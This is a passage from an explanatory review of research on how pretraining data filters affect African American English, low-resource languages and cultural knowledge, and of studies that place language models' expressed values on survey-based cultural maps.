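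This experiment depends on the classifier's most confident labels, which the annotators had rejected most often in C4. If RedPajama-v2 has the same problem, the "African American" group contained many lists of search terms, and a filter that removed them worked as intended. The result is consistent with bias against the dialect but can't establish how strong that bias is.

The researchers ran a second experiment on conversation transcripts, hip hop lyrics and tweets, none of which came from a web crawl. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than either the lyrics or the tweets. The experiment included no mainstream English for comparison, so it can't show whether the filters would have been more likely to keep similar conversations in that dialect. It does suggest that the filters don't always reject text that uses the grammar of African American English.

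### How much of this is the filters' fault?

Developers have good reasons to filter. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, pages whose best language score is below 0.65 usually contain no natural text. Deas and colleagues' annotators judged many of the texts that C4's word list removed to be inappropriate or stereotyped. Models trained on filtered text also tend to get higher test scores.

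A filter can be right about most of what it removes and still be unfair if its errors fall mainly on a few groups. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual tests contain hardly any African American English, so test scores are unlikely to reveal this problem. A model could lose most of its exposure to the dialect and still score the same.

Removal also isn't always harmful. Lucy and colleagues note that some writers would prefer that companies not train models on their work. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English, but such a chatbot still has to understand what its users write.

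A stronger defence is that the text was scarce before any filter ran. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because natural conversation of the kind the filters tended to keep is rarely available online. Their counts support this for ordinary filters. C4's word list kept about 58% of the documents labelled African American English and 94% of those labelled White-aligned, which is enough to explain the fall in African American English's share from 0.11% to 0.07%. Dropping the list would only restore the 0.11%, and even the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 has 0.18%. Undoing the filters would therefore close very little of the gap between these shares and the African American share of the US population, which is about 13%. That figure isn't the right target, though, because many African Americans don't use the variety, and those who do may rarely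 write it on public web pages.

The defence is weaker for strict quality classifiers. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu have the same source, so only the selection for educational value can explain the thirtyfold difference between them. Some of that difference is probably lyrics and lists of search terms that the classifier was right to reject. Finding out how much would require native speakers to judge a sample of what it removed.

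## Training experiments that change the filter

FineWeb-Edu has about a thirtieth of FineWeb's share of African American English, but a model trained on it might still learn the dialect from the little that remains. Researchers can test whether a filter changes a model by running an ablation, which compares models trained with and without that filter. Most ablations measure knowledge and reasoning, though a few measure something closer to culture.

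### One change at a time in nine languages

For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.46 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. They trained separate models for Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish, so text in another language could not make up for what a filter removed. Within each comparison, the models had the same design, split text into tokens in the same way and trained on the same number of tokens.

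Finding usable tests took a lot of work. The researchers tried 197 and kept 84. In a usable test, scores had to rise as training went on, end clearly above guessing, and stay stable when only the random seed or the random sample of text changed. (The seed sets the random choices made in training.) To average tests with different numbers of answer options, they rescaled each score $s$ against the score $b$ that guessing would give:

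$$s' = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

A model that answers 40% of four-option questions correctly scores (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. Average scores of around 10% are normal for models this small.

Fixing the number of training tokens makes the comparison fair, but it also hides one drawback of filtering. Suppose a filter cuts a language's text from 100 billion tokens to 40 billion, and two models each train on 29 billion tokens, one from the unfiltered text and one from the filtered text. The experiment shows whether a model learns more from the average page after filtering than before. It doesn't measure the effect of losing 60 billion tokens, because neither model trains on all the text available to it. In a language with only 50 million tokens, losing text could matter more than anything else, but the corpus is too small for this kind of experiment.

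Penedo and colleagues compared two language identifiers, fastText's 176-language identifier and GlotLID, by training separate models on all the pages each one assigned to a given language. GlotLID's pages produced better models in the larger languages and slightly worse ones in the smaller languages. The researchers chose GlotLID anyway because it covers about ten times as many languages.

Another set of experiments changed the confidence threshold. The table shows some of the results for Swahili and Hindi.

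| Language | Threshold | Documents removed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | None | 0% | 8.8% |
| Swahili | 0.167 | 30% | 9.2% |
| Swahili | 0.186 | 50% | 10.9% |
| Swahili | 0.300 | 64% | 10.9% |
| Swahili | 0.544 | 70% | 11.6% |
| Hindi | None | 0% | 9.7% |
| Hindi | 0.483 | 5% | 9.8% |
| Hindi | 0.669 | 20% | 9.3% |
| Hindi | 0.862 | 50% | 8.7% |

Penedo and colleagues describe a threshold of around 0.3 as the best for Swahili, although the highest score came at 0.544. At either threshold, the Swahili model improved after filtering removed about two thirds of the documents, probably because many of them were not in Swahili. The Hindi model got slightly worse when half of its documents were removed. Their formula for setting thresholds gives 0.68 for Hindi. The tested thresholds on either side of that value scored 9.3% and 9.5%, both a little below the score with no threshold.

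The Turkish results show how much of the difference between scores could be chance. Thresholds of 0.704, 0.724 and 0.750 remove 5.0%, 6.1% and 6.6% of the Turkish documents, so the three models trained on almost the same text, yet they scored 10.3%, 9.3% and 10.2%. If a one-point difference can arise this easily, Swahili's gain of two to three points is probably real, but the Hindi loss may not be, and it is still unclear whether 0.3 or 0.544 is the better threshold for Swahili.

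The researchers then trained models for longer, on 350 billion tokens, to measure what each pipeline step adds. Language filtering, deduplication, quality rules and a final step called rehydration each improved performance overall. Deduplication helped much more in some languages than in others, with no clear relation to how much text the language has.

Rehydration restores some of the repetition that deduplication removed. The pipeline repeats a document up to ten times, depending on how many copies it originally had and how often the quality rules reject documents with that number of copies. In French, the rules rejected pages unusually often if they had no copies or a very large number, so these pages count once. Pages with a moderate number of copies count for more. Rehydration raises test scores, but it can give a personal blog post a tenth of the weight of an article that several sites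 reprinted.

Models trained on the finished corpus beat those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. The developers had not used five of the 14 (German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese) when designing the filters, so the benefit extends beyond the languages they tuned for. But the comparison relied on tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning, many of them translated from English. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that such translations tend to fit other cultures poorly.

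### Quality classifiers that work across languages

A quality classifier needs examples of good writing, and many languages have too few. Two studies from 2026 tested whether larger languages can supply them. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) used XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on 100 languages, to turn each page into a list of 768 numbers. Pages with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, even in different languages. The study then trained a small network on these numbers to distinguish good examples, such as exam questions and encyclopedia-style answers, from random pages in FineWeb2.

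The researchers kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages and trained billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Languages the classifier learned from | French | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 39.5 | 36.4 | 40.2 |
| The same language only | 40.9 | 37.5 | 41.9 |
| Many languages | 40.6 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic | 41.5 | – | – |

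The Nordic classifier seems to have selected French text about as well as the French classifier, even though it was trained on no French. The text it selected gave the best result in the table, but its lead over the French classifier was only 0.6 points, and changing the random seed alone moved French results by 0.8. Turki and colleagues can't tell whether their classifiers detect good writing or just formatting that the good examples share across languages, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles.

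Keeping only 10% of pages may be too strict. For French, keeping 15% raised the average score from 40.6 to 42.1, and the score on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, from 42.2 to 47.3. This could mean that strict filters discard knowledge about particular places. But the classifier's examples of good writing included questions from INCLUDE, so the filter partly selected for text that resembles the test, which makes any result on INCLUDE hard to interpret.

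Arabic had less text, so a strict cut meant training on the same pages repeatedly. With the multilingual classifier, keeping 56% of the pages gave an average score of 37.6, while keeping 10% and repeating them ten times gave 37.0. This 0.6-point drop is small, but about twice the effect of changing the seed in Arabic (0.3 points), and the French-style cut also lowered the score with the Arabic-only classifier. Few other results measure how much losing text lowers a model's score. The drop is probably larger in languages with much less text than Arabic, none of which Turki and colleagues tested.

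Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to more than 100 languages in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. They used a language model to translate about 5 million web pages into English, then scored the translations with two existing English classifiers: FineWeb-Edu's, and one from the DCLM corpus that gives high scores to text resembling instructions and answers. They then trained a small network to predict these scores from the original pages, so later pages needed no translation.

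| Selection | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 38.5 | 44.0 | 52.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier, adapted | 41.4 | 45.0 | 53.2 |
| DCLM's classifier, adapted | 40.9 | 45.3 | 53.4 |

The gain shrinks from nearly three points for the smallest model to about half a point for the largest. The smallest model was trained only on filtered text, whereas the largest had already been trained on 9.5 trillion tokens of other text, and the researchers changed only the last 63 billion, less than 1% of its training. The smaller gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that filtering matters less for larger models.

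Applying an English idea of quality to other languages could also remove local knowledge, but the INCLUDE scores show no sign of this. At the smallest size, the models trained on the adapted FineWeb-Edu selection scored 29.1, against 28.2 with no quality classifier. At the largest, the scores were 38.2 and 38.0. This comparison is more informative than Turki and colleagues' because FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects for educational value and didn't use INCLUDE's questions as examples. However, an educational filter might be expected to do well on this kind of test, and it could still discard text about customs that exams don't cover.

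CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different cultures, comes closer to that concern. The largest model scored 57.6% before the final phase of training. After that phase, it scored 61.6% when the adapted classifier had been trained on all the languages and 59.3% when the classifier had been trained on English alone. A classifier trained only on English may therefore select text with less cultural knowledge. The evidence is weak because the researchers trained only one model in each condition and some countries have very few questions. France's scores were all either 57.1% or 64.3%, a difference consistent with one answer out of 14. The researchers also didn't run this test on a model trained on unfiltered text, so the results can't show whether quality filtering itself adds or removes cultural knowledge.

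For languages outside the 100 largest in FineWeb2, Sabolčec and colleagues tested the selection by comparing the classifier's scores with ratings from three large language models, rather than by training models on the selected text. The scores correlated with the ratings, with two exceptions. But the three models may judge these languages poorly, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the classifier works.

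### Cleaner text in Basque and in African languages

The best-known evidence that cleaner text may not help much comes from Basque. For *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022), Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues built a corpus called EusCrawl from 33 hand-picked Basque websites, mostly news sites. Native speakers read 100 documents from each of three corpora, EusCrawl and the filtered web corpora mC4 and CC100, without knowing which corpus a document came from. The researchers also trained a RoBERTa language model on each corpus and another on the Basque Wikipedia.

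| Corpus | Tokens | Documents judged high-quality | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mC4 | 1,004 million | Under 33% | 67.2 |
| CC100 | 416 million | Under 33% | 67.9 |
| EusCrawl | 423 million | 66% | 66.5 |
| Wikipedia | 66 million | Not judged | 58.9 |

EusCrawl had at least twice the share of good documents found in the two web corpora, but training on it gave no better results overall. The tests covered sorting texts by topic, detecting sentiment and stance, finding names and answering questions. EusCrawl did best at finding names, which are common in news articles. It did worse than both web corpora on sentiment and stance, where the test texts were tweets. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that the amount of text and its range of subjects matter more than its quality, which would also explain Wikipedia's poor result.

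The amount of high-quality text doesn't explain CC100's slightly higher score either. If the share of good documents roughly matches the share of good text, EusCrawl has about 280 million tokens of high-quality text and CC100 has at most 140 million. The model must therefore have learned something from the text that readers rated as mediocre, perhaps because even untidy pages provide examples of Basque.

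Artetxe and colleagues also found that much of the text on the 33 websites was missing from mC4 and CC100, even though both corpora were meant to cover Basque. They report that Common Crawl had never collected some of it and that the filters had removed some valid text, but they don't say how much was missing for each reason.

By contrast, Oladipo, Adeyemi and colleagues reported in *Better Quality Pre-training Data and T5 Models for African Languages* (2023) that cleaner text improved their models. They introduced WURA, a corpus that covers 16 African languages as well as English, French, Arabic and Portuguese. According to *Lugha-Llama* (2025), they inspected and cleaned mC4 and crawled African websites to build it.

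At least four differences could reconcile the two findings:

- **What was wrong with the original text.** Much of what readers disliked in the Basque corpora was disjointed, cluttered or empty text, which can still teach a model Basque. Some of mC4's African corpora had a more basic problem, such as the Kinyarwanda in its Shona corpus. Removing text in the wrong language should help more than removing clumsy text in the right one.
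- **What replaced it.** EusCrawl swapped varied web text for mostly news. WURA kept the usable part of mC4 and added new sites, so its developers improved the quality without giving up as much variety.
- **What the models had to do.** The Basque models only classified text or picked out answers. The WURA models can also write, and Artetxe and colleagues suggest that quality may matter more for writing, because a model can reproduce the faults of its training text.
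- **What else changed.** The WURA model, AfriTeVa V2, specialises in 20 languages, while mT5, Google's model trained on mC4, covers 101. *AfriHG* (2024) gives their sizes as 313 million and 580 million parameters. A better score for AfriTeVa V2 could come from the cleaning, the added websites or the narrower range of languages.

The first difference seems the most important, but because of the last, WURA's results can't confirm this. A better-controlled experiment would train identical models on one of mC4's worst African corpora before and after cleaning, with no new text. Even this could give mixed results, since the small Acehnese model did worse on cleaned Wikipedia text.

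### The other languages inside English models

Filtering errors can also help a language. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) argue in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* that models trained on "English" text can handle other languages partly because the filters missed some non-English text and the models learned from it.

English corpora are so large that even a small error rate could give a model more text in some languages than those languages' own corpora contain. If 0.1% of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens were in other languages, that would be 15 billion tokens, about 35 times the size of the Basque corpus EusCrawl.

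The same finding complicates any experiment on missing text. A model can learn some Basque from stray pages in English and Spanish corpora, even after the Basque corpus is removed. The leaked text probably isn't typical of what Basque speakers write, because an English filter is more likely to let through a foreign page that contains a lot of English, such as a product page with English menus.

### Photographs from rich and poor homes

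The most direct test of how a filter affects cultural knowledge comes from models that learn from images and text together. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) studied SigLIP, a Google model that learns to turn an image and its caption into similar vectors. To identify an object in a photo, the model compares the photo's vector with those of possible labels, such as "stove" and "sofa", and chooses the closest.

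Developers of image-text models often keep only images with English captions. Pouget and colleagues compared three versions of the same web collection: only the image-caption pairs in English, all the pairs in their original languages, and all the pairs with non-English captions translated into English. Each model trained on 10 billion pairs. They trained three models on each version using different random seeds, so their results are more reliable than those of most experiments described here.

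They used four tests with images from many parts of the world. Dollar Street contains photos of household items from 63 countries, along with each household's income. GeoDE has photos of everyday objects from six world regions, and a set of landmark photos covers 84 countries. For MaRVL, native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose both the concepts and the images. ImageNet (recognising objects) and COCO (matching photos and captions) are the usual tests, and most of their photos come from Western countries. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

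| Test | English captions only | All captions | All captions, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| COCO, finding the photo | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

The English-only models did best on the usual tests and worst on all four of the more diverse ones. A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO would conclude that the filter improves the model. In one example, an English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, while a model trained on all the captions identified it correctly.

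The differences between the English-only and translated versions are statistically significant in every row. Without translation, the gains on Dollar Street and GeoDE are small enough to be due to chance, partly because the test labels are in English, which suits a model trained only on English captions. The translated version's captions are also all in English, so its advantage must come from the additional images and what their captions describe, not from training on more languages.

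Poorer households lost the most from the filter. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of items from households with incomes below $200 a month and 62.4% from those with at least $1,998, a gap of 32.5 points. Removing the filter and training on the translated global data narrowed the gap by about a sixth, to 27.4 points, so the rest must have other causes. The global data raised accuracy most for regions such as Africa and South America and slightly lowered it for North America and Europe. On MaRVL, it helped with the Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin concepts but made little difference for Swahili and Tamil.

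The researchers also tested how much the image vectors reveal about where a photo was taken, by training a simple classifier on up to 25 examples per country to guess the country. On GeoDE, it was right 23.2% of the time with vectors from the English-only model and 37.1% with those from the model trained on all the original captions. This test doesn't use labels or captions, so the English-only model had learned less about how places differ in appearance.

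A multilingual test can miss these differences. XM3600 has 100 photos for each of 36 languages, with captions by native speakers. Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference between the three versions when the captions were in English or translated into English. Tourists probably took most of the photos of non-Western countries, and 12 of the 100 photos from the Arab world showed cars.

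Later training can change the results in both directions. A model that spent five sixths of its training on the translated global data and the rest on English captions scored 70.3% on ImageNet, almost the same as the English-only models, and 45.9% on landmarks, two points above them. A model that started with English captions and spent the last third of its training on global data reached 49.2% on landmarks, close to the 49.5% of the fully global models, but its ImageNet score fell to 68.4%. The text and images a model sees last seem to have an especially large influence, so later training can undo some of a filter's effect during pretraining.

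These results are strong evidence that a filter can change which places and households a model can recognise. But the filter deliberately removed all captions in other languages, which changes the training data much more than a language identifier that mislabels a small share of pages. The figures therefore don't measure the effect of such mistakes. The tests also measure recognition rather than values. They can show whether a model recognises a wood-burning stove, but not whether it favours a particular view of who should do the cooking. Pouget and colleagues don't define cultural diversity precisely, and they mainly compare countries, regions and income groups.

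### Text-only experiments on culture

Two studies from 2026 varied the text given to language models and measured something closer to norms. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models of 310 million parameters to test whether a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. Some models learned only English, while others also learned Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

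To measure this, the researchers drew lines between pairs of opposites, such as "red" and "white" or "individual" and "collective", in each model's internal vectors and looked at where English concepts fell along each line. A wedding dress might be closer to white in one model and closer to red in another. Two models can store the same relationships in different orientations, so the researchers first rotated one model's vectors until 3,000 common English words lined up with the other's as closely as possible. They then compared 1,000 different concepts along 50 lines.

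A model that learns two languages has either read less English or trained for longer than one that learns only English, and either could cause a difference. The researchers therefore matched the amount of English in some comparisons and the total amount of training in others, and ran each kind with the same English documents and with different ones, for a total of 32 comparisons across eight languages. In all of them, the two-language model differed from the English-only model by more than the average difference between English-only models with different seeds, although the results for some languages were very uncertain.

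So adding a language to the training data can change how a model relates concepts in English, even when it reads just as much English. It is plausible, then, that losing a language would also affect how the model handles other languages. The study doesn't show that the changes reflect what speakers of the added language believe, because the researchers didn't compare them with anyone's opinions. They also trained only one model for each two-language condition. They measured internal vectors rather than answers, so nobody knows whether a user would notice a difference.

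In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured models' answers, including answers about values and norms. They changed the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned three models, from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, on Arabic, Japanese or Chinese datasets.

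In their controlled experiment, they ranked examples within each dataset by features such as vocabulary variety and similarity of meaning. They trained one copy of a model on top-ranked examples, another on bottom-ranked examples, and a third on the same number of random examples. Most of the Arabic and Japanese sets had about 2,000 examples. Each row in the table covers 15 comparisons, from five datasets and three models.

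| Examples chosen | Better than random on most tests | Tied | Worse on most tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, top of a ranking based mainly on meaning | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Japanese, bottom of the same ranking | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Arabic, top of a ranking based mainly on vocabulary | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Arabic, bottom of the same ranking | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The Japanese result suggests that choosing examples by their language can improve a model's scores on cultural tests. The Arabic result is harder to explain, because examples from both ends of the ranking beat random ones. If rich vocabulary explained the gains, the bottom of the ranking should have done worse. Some of the apparent gains may therefore be due to chance. A selection that helped one model also sometimes harmed another. The Chinese sets were smaller and showed no consistent pattern.

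Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing whether selecting text changes a model's values. But the researchers selected examples by style and meaning, not by who wrote them, so the results don't show what happens when web filtering removes one community's writing. The scores also combine knowledge, values and norms, so a model could score higher than one trained on a random selection by learning more facts about Japan, while its answers about right and wrong stayed the same.

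## What value surveys of finished models show

The fine-tuning experiments at least controlled what the models learned from. Most research on models' values instead gives a finished model questions from surveys of people and compares its answers with those of people in different countries. This shows which values the model expresses, but finding out why is harder because companies publish little about how they trained their models.

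### How a model gets a place on the map

The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family, politics and trust since the early 1980s, and it now covers 120 countries and territories. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its results to draw a map of the world's values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) defines the two axes:

- **Traditional versus secular-rational values** (vertical) measures how large a role religion plays in a society. Secular societies also tend to put less weight on authority and to accept divorce and abortion more readily.
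- **Survival versus self-expression values** (horizontal) measures how freely people can plan their lives without regard to obligations to their relatives. Self-expression values go with trust and tolerance, while survival values put economic and physical security first.

Ten questions determine a country's position. Each has some effect on both coordinates, but five mainly affect one axis and five the other.

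| Mainly survival or self-expression | Mainly traditional or secular-rational |
|---|---|
| How happy are you? | How important is God in your life? |
| Can you trust most people? | Is abortion justifiable? |
| Have you signed a petition? | How proud are you of your nationality? |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | Would more respect for authority be good? |
| Should the country put order and stable prices first, or free speech and a say in government? | Which qualities should children learn, such as independence or obedience? |

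Researchers first standardise each answer by subtracting the average for that question and dividing by the standard deviation. A method called principal component analysis then finds the weighted sums of the ten answers that capture the most variation among respondents. The first two, PC1 and PC2, give the coordinates:

$$x = 1.81 \cdot \text{PC1} + 0.38 \qquad y = 1.61 \cdot \text{PC2} - 0.01$$

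A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. Researchers place a model by asking it the same questions and applying the same weights to its answers.

A country's position on the map averages the answers of people who disagree, while a model may give the same answer every time. A model that always rates homosexuality 10 out of 10 is placed like a country where everyone gives that answer, and no such country exists. The model can therefore land outside the range of real countries even if each of its answers would be ordinary for a person. The map's two dimensions also capture only 39% of the variation in the answers.

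### The resemblance to Western countries

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, asked OpenAI's GPT each of the survey's questions 1,000 times. They compared the results with answers from 94,278 people in 65 countries, using 262 variables instead of the ten behind the map. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were farthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

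The researchers then measured how well GPT's answers matched each country's. The match got worse as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries. It improved with income per head and with the UN's Human Development Index, both with a correlation of 0.85. GPT may therefore resemble people in rich countries as much as people in Western ones, and these figures can't separate the two.

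The similarity extended beyond opinions. Asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" go together, people in Western countries more often choose hair and beard, because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often choose hair and shampoo, because one is used on the other. On 20 such questions, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

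*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used the ten map questions. Its latest version covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and 107 countries and territories. The researchers told each model to answer as "an average human being" or used a similar phrase. All five models fell on the self-expression side, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models varied more on the vertical axis, with no trend over time.

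Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is that people in Western countries wrote most of the training text. Tao and colleagues list three possible causes: prompts in English, a skewed training corpus, and the values of developers based in the United States. Later papers often credit them with the training-text explanation alone.

When the prompt described the respondent as someone born and living in Jordan, the distance between GPT-4o's answers and Jordanians' fell from 4.10 to 0.36. This counts against the simplest version of the training-text explanation, because GPT-4o had evidently learned enough to answer like Jordanians, even though it didn't do so by default. The method wasn't reliable, however. It brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of 71% of countries, but for Finland the distance grew from 0.20 to 2.43.

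### How much of a position is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether such positions are reliable. They gave the ten questions to 12 models in 30 wordings, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones (neutral, friendly and combative). They also repeated one wording ten times to measure random variation. The table gives each model's position under the neutral tone. The last column shows the number of questions on which noise exceeded the differences between models.

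| Model | Developed in | Self-expression (x) | Secular-rational (y) | Questions with too much noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | US | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | US | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | US | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | US | – | – | 4 of 8 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
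| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | Saudi Arabia and China | – | – | 4 of 9 |

All ten models placed on the map, including the four Chinese ones, are in its self-expressive half. On the other axis, six are on the secular side and four on the traditional side. The models therefore share a lean towards self-expression, but not towards Western values in general.

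The other two models have no position because they refused some questions. Llama3.1-8B did not rate homosexuality or abortion in any of the 30 wordings, and AceGPT-7B did not rate national pride. Safety training probably causes many such refusals, and it affects the questions on which countries differ most.

To measure noise, Nguyen and Ahmad calculate a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

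$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The ratio's numerator adds two standard deviations, one across repeated runs of the same prompt and one across the 30 wordings. The denominator is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. Suppose a model rates the importance of God from 1 to 10. If its answers vary by 0.3 between runs and 0.9 between wordings, and the models' averages vary by 1.0, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.9)/1.0 = 1.2, so the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. If the averages varied by 3.0, the ratio would be 0.4.

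The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 valid combinations of model and question (42%). The questions on abortion and national priorities were the least reliable. Small changes to a question also affected the ratio. For one question, the median rose from 0.95 with the survey's own wording to 1.45 when the researchers asked about "the role of God" instead.

Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in Tao and colleagues' results. It moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. Claiming that one model is "closer to Sweden" than another therefore requires much more evidence than a pair of coordinates.

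The shared lean is better supported, because the ratio compares models with each other and not with countries. For example, all 12 models might rate the importance of God between 2 and 4 while people in some country average 9.5. The ratio could then be well above 1 because the models are so similar, even though every model would be far from that country's average.

Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training data explains the models' lean towards self-expressive values. If it did, they argue, models made for other populations should be closer to those populations' values. But the Qwen models stayed on the self-expressive side, and AceGPT, which its developers adapted to Arabic, couldn't be placed because it was missing an answer. When the researchers filled in that answer with a neutral value, AceGPT's position wasn't near any Arab country.

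This is weaker evidence than it seems, because AceGPT's developers built it by further training Llama 2, which had learned mostly from English text, so it doesn't test what pretraining on Arabic would do. Chinese developers also train on a great deal of English text. All the questions were in English, which might draw out whatever a model learned from English text. The results still count against the idea that a model takes on a population's values because its developers belong to that population or adapted the model to its language.

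### Newer models

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) put the ten questions to GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which seem to be the newest models with published results on them. It asked the models to represent 40 countries rather than answer for themselves. They placed the countries accurately but were unreliable about how and when each country's values had changed. This supports the earlier evidence that models learn what people in different countries think, whatever their default answers are.

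*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared leading models with people on Schwartz's values, a standard list that includes benevolence, tradition and power. The models' answers clustered outside the human range, at the end people most approve of. Part of this may come from comparing a model's repeated answers with those of people who disagree with each other, but the result suggests that these models don't simply reproduce an average of the people who wrote their training text.

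*GYROval* (2026) measures models' values with 225 scenarios in English and Russian, and avoids placing models on the map. Its scores are shares of responses, while a country's coordinates come from standardised survey answers, so the two are in different units.

### The language of the question and the user's country

If a model learned Indian values mainly from Hindi text, it might express them when asked a question in Hindi. In that case, losing Hindi text could change the answers Hindi speakers get. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) separated the effect of language from the effect of the user's stated country.

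The study gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, the user's family is pressing them to marry someone they feel nothing for. Some prompts included a sentence such as "I am from India" just before the final question, and some were in the country's main language. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The table gives the average scores.

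| | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 | 3.71 |
| The country's main language | 3.94 | 3.74 |

Once the user had named a country, the language made almost no difference on average. Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, but Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, so the two differences cancelled out in the average. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. The effects for Claude and Gemini fall just short of statistical significance after correcting for testing three models, so they may be due to chance.

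Naming a country seems to matter more, lowering the average score for English prompts by half a point. But the scoring models also knew which country the user came from, and may have scored advice to an Indian user differently from the same advice to an American. Comparing languages avoids this problem because the country stays the same.

Jeripity Venkata also reports that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than people's own values, but this figure is much less reliable. Several of the study's national averages are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which it describes as the ends of the answer scale. A country could have such an average only if every respondent gave the same extreme answer. One average for India is also inconsistent, appearing as 2.08 in the text and 1.00 in the table.

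Two other studies found that language changes a model's answers, but not in ways that match national cultures. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements with survey data. The judgements varied with the language of the prompt but did not reproduce the differences between countries, and they again matched rich Western countries best.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) tested political neutrality on 14 topics in 16 languages. The language of the prompt shifted what a model treated as the neutral position, but no language leaned consistently in one direction across topics. The researchers grouped languages by their results and compared the groups with a well-known division of the world into civilisations, such as Western, Islamic and Hindu. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match, the median across 330 versions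 of the analysis was 0.03.

### American and Chinese models

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed with 281 statements from an online debating site, used instead of survey questions. The statements relate to the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, such as acceptance of unequal power.

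The American models generally gave answers in favor of governments banning unpaid internships, and the Chinese models tended to give answers against it. Negru and colleagues interpret this as a difference in acceptance of hierarchy. On all six dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do in surveys.

That comparison used only the statements on which the groups disagreed, which exaggerates the difference between them. When all the relevant statements were included, the two models from each country often had little in common. On acceptance of unequal power, for example, GPT-4.1 was closer to Qwen than to Llama, and DeepSeek was closer to Llama than to Qwen. The same four models also helped decide what agreement with each statement meant, although human annotators checked a sample.

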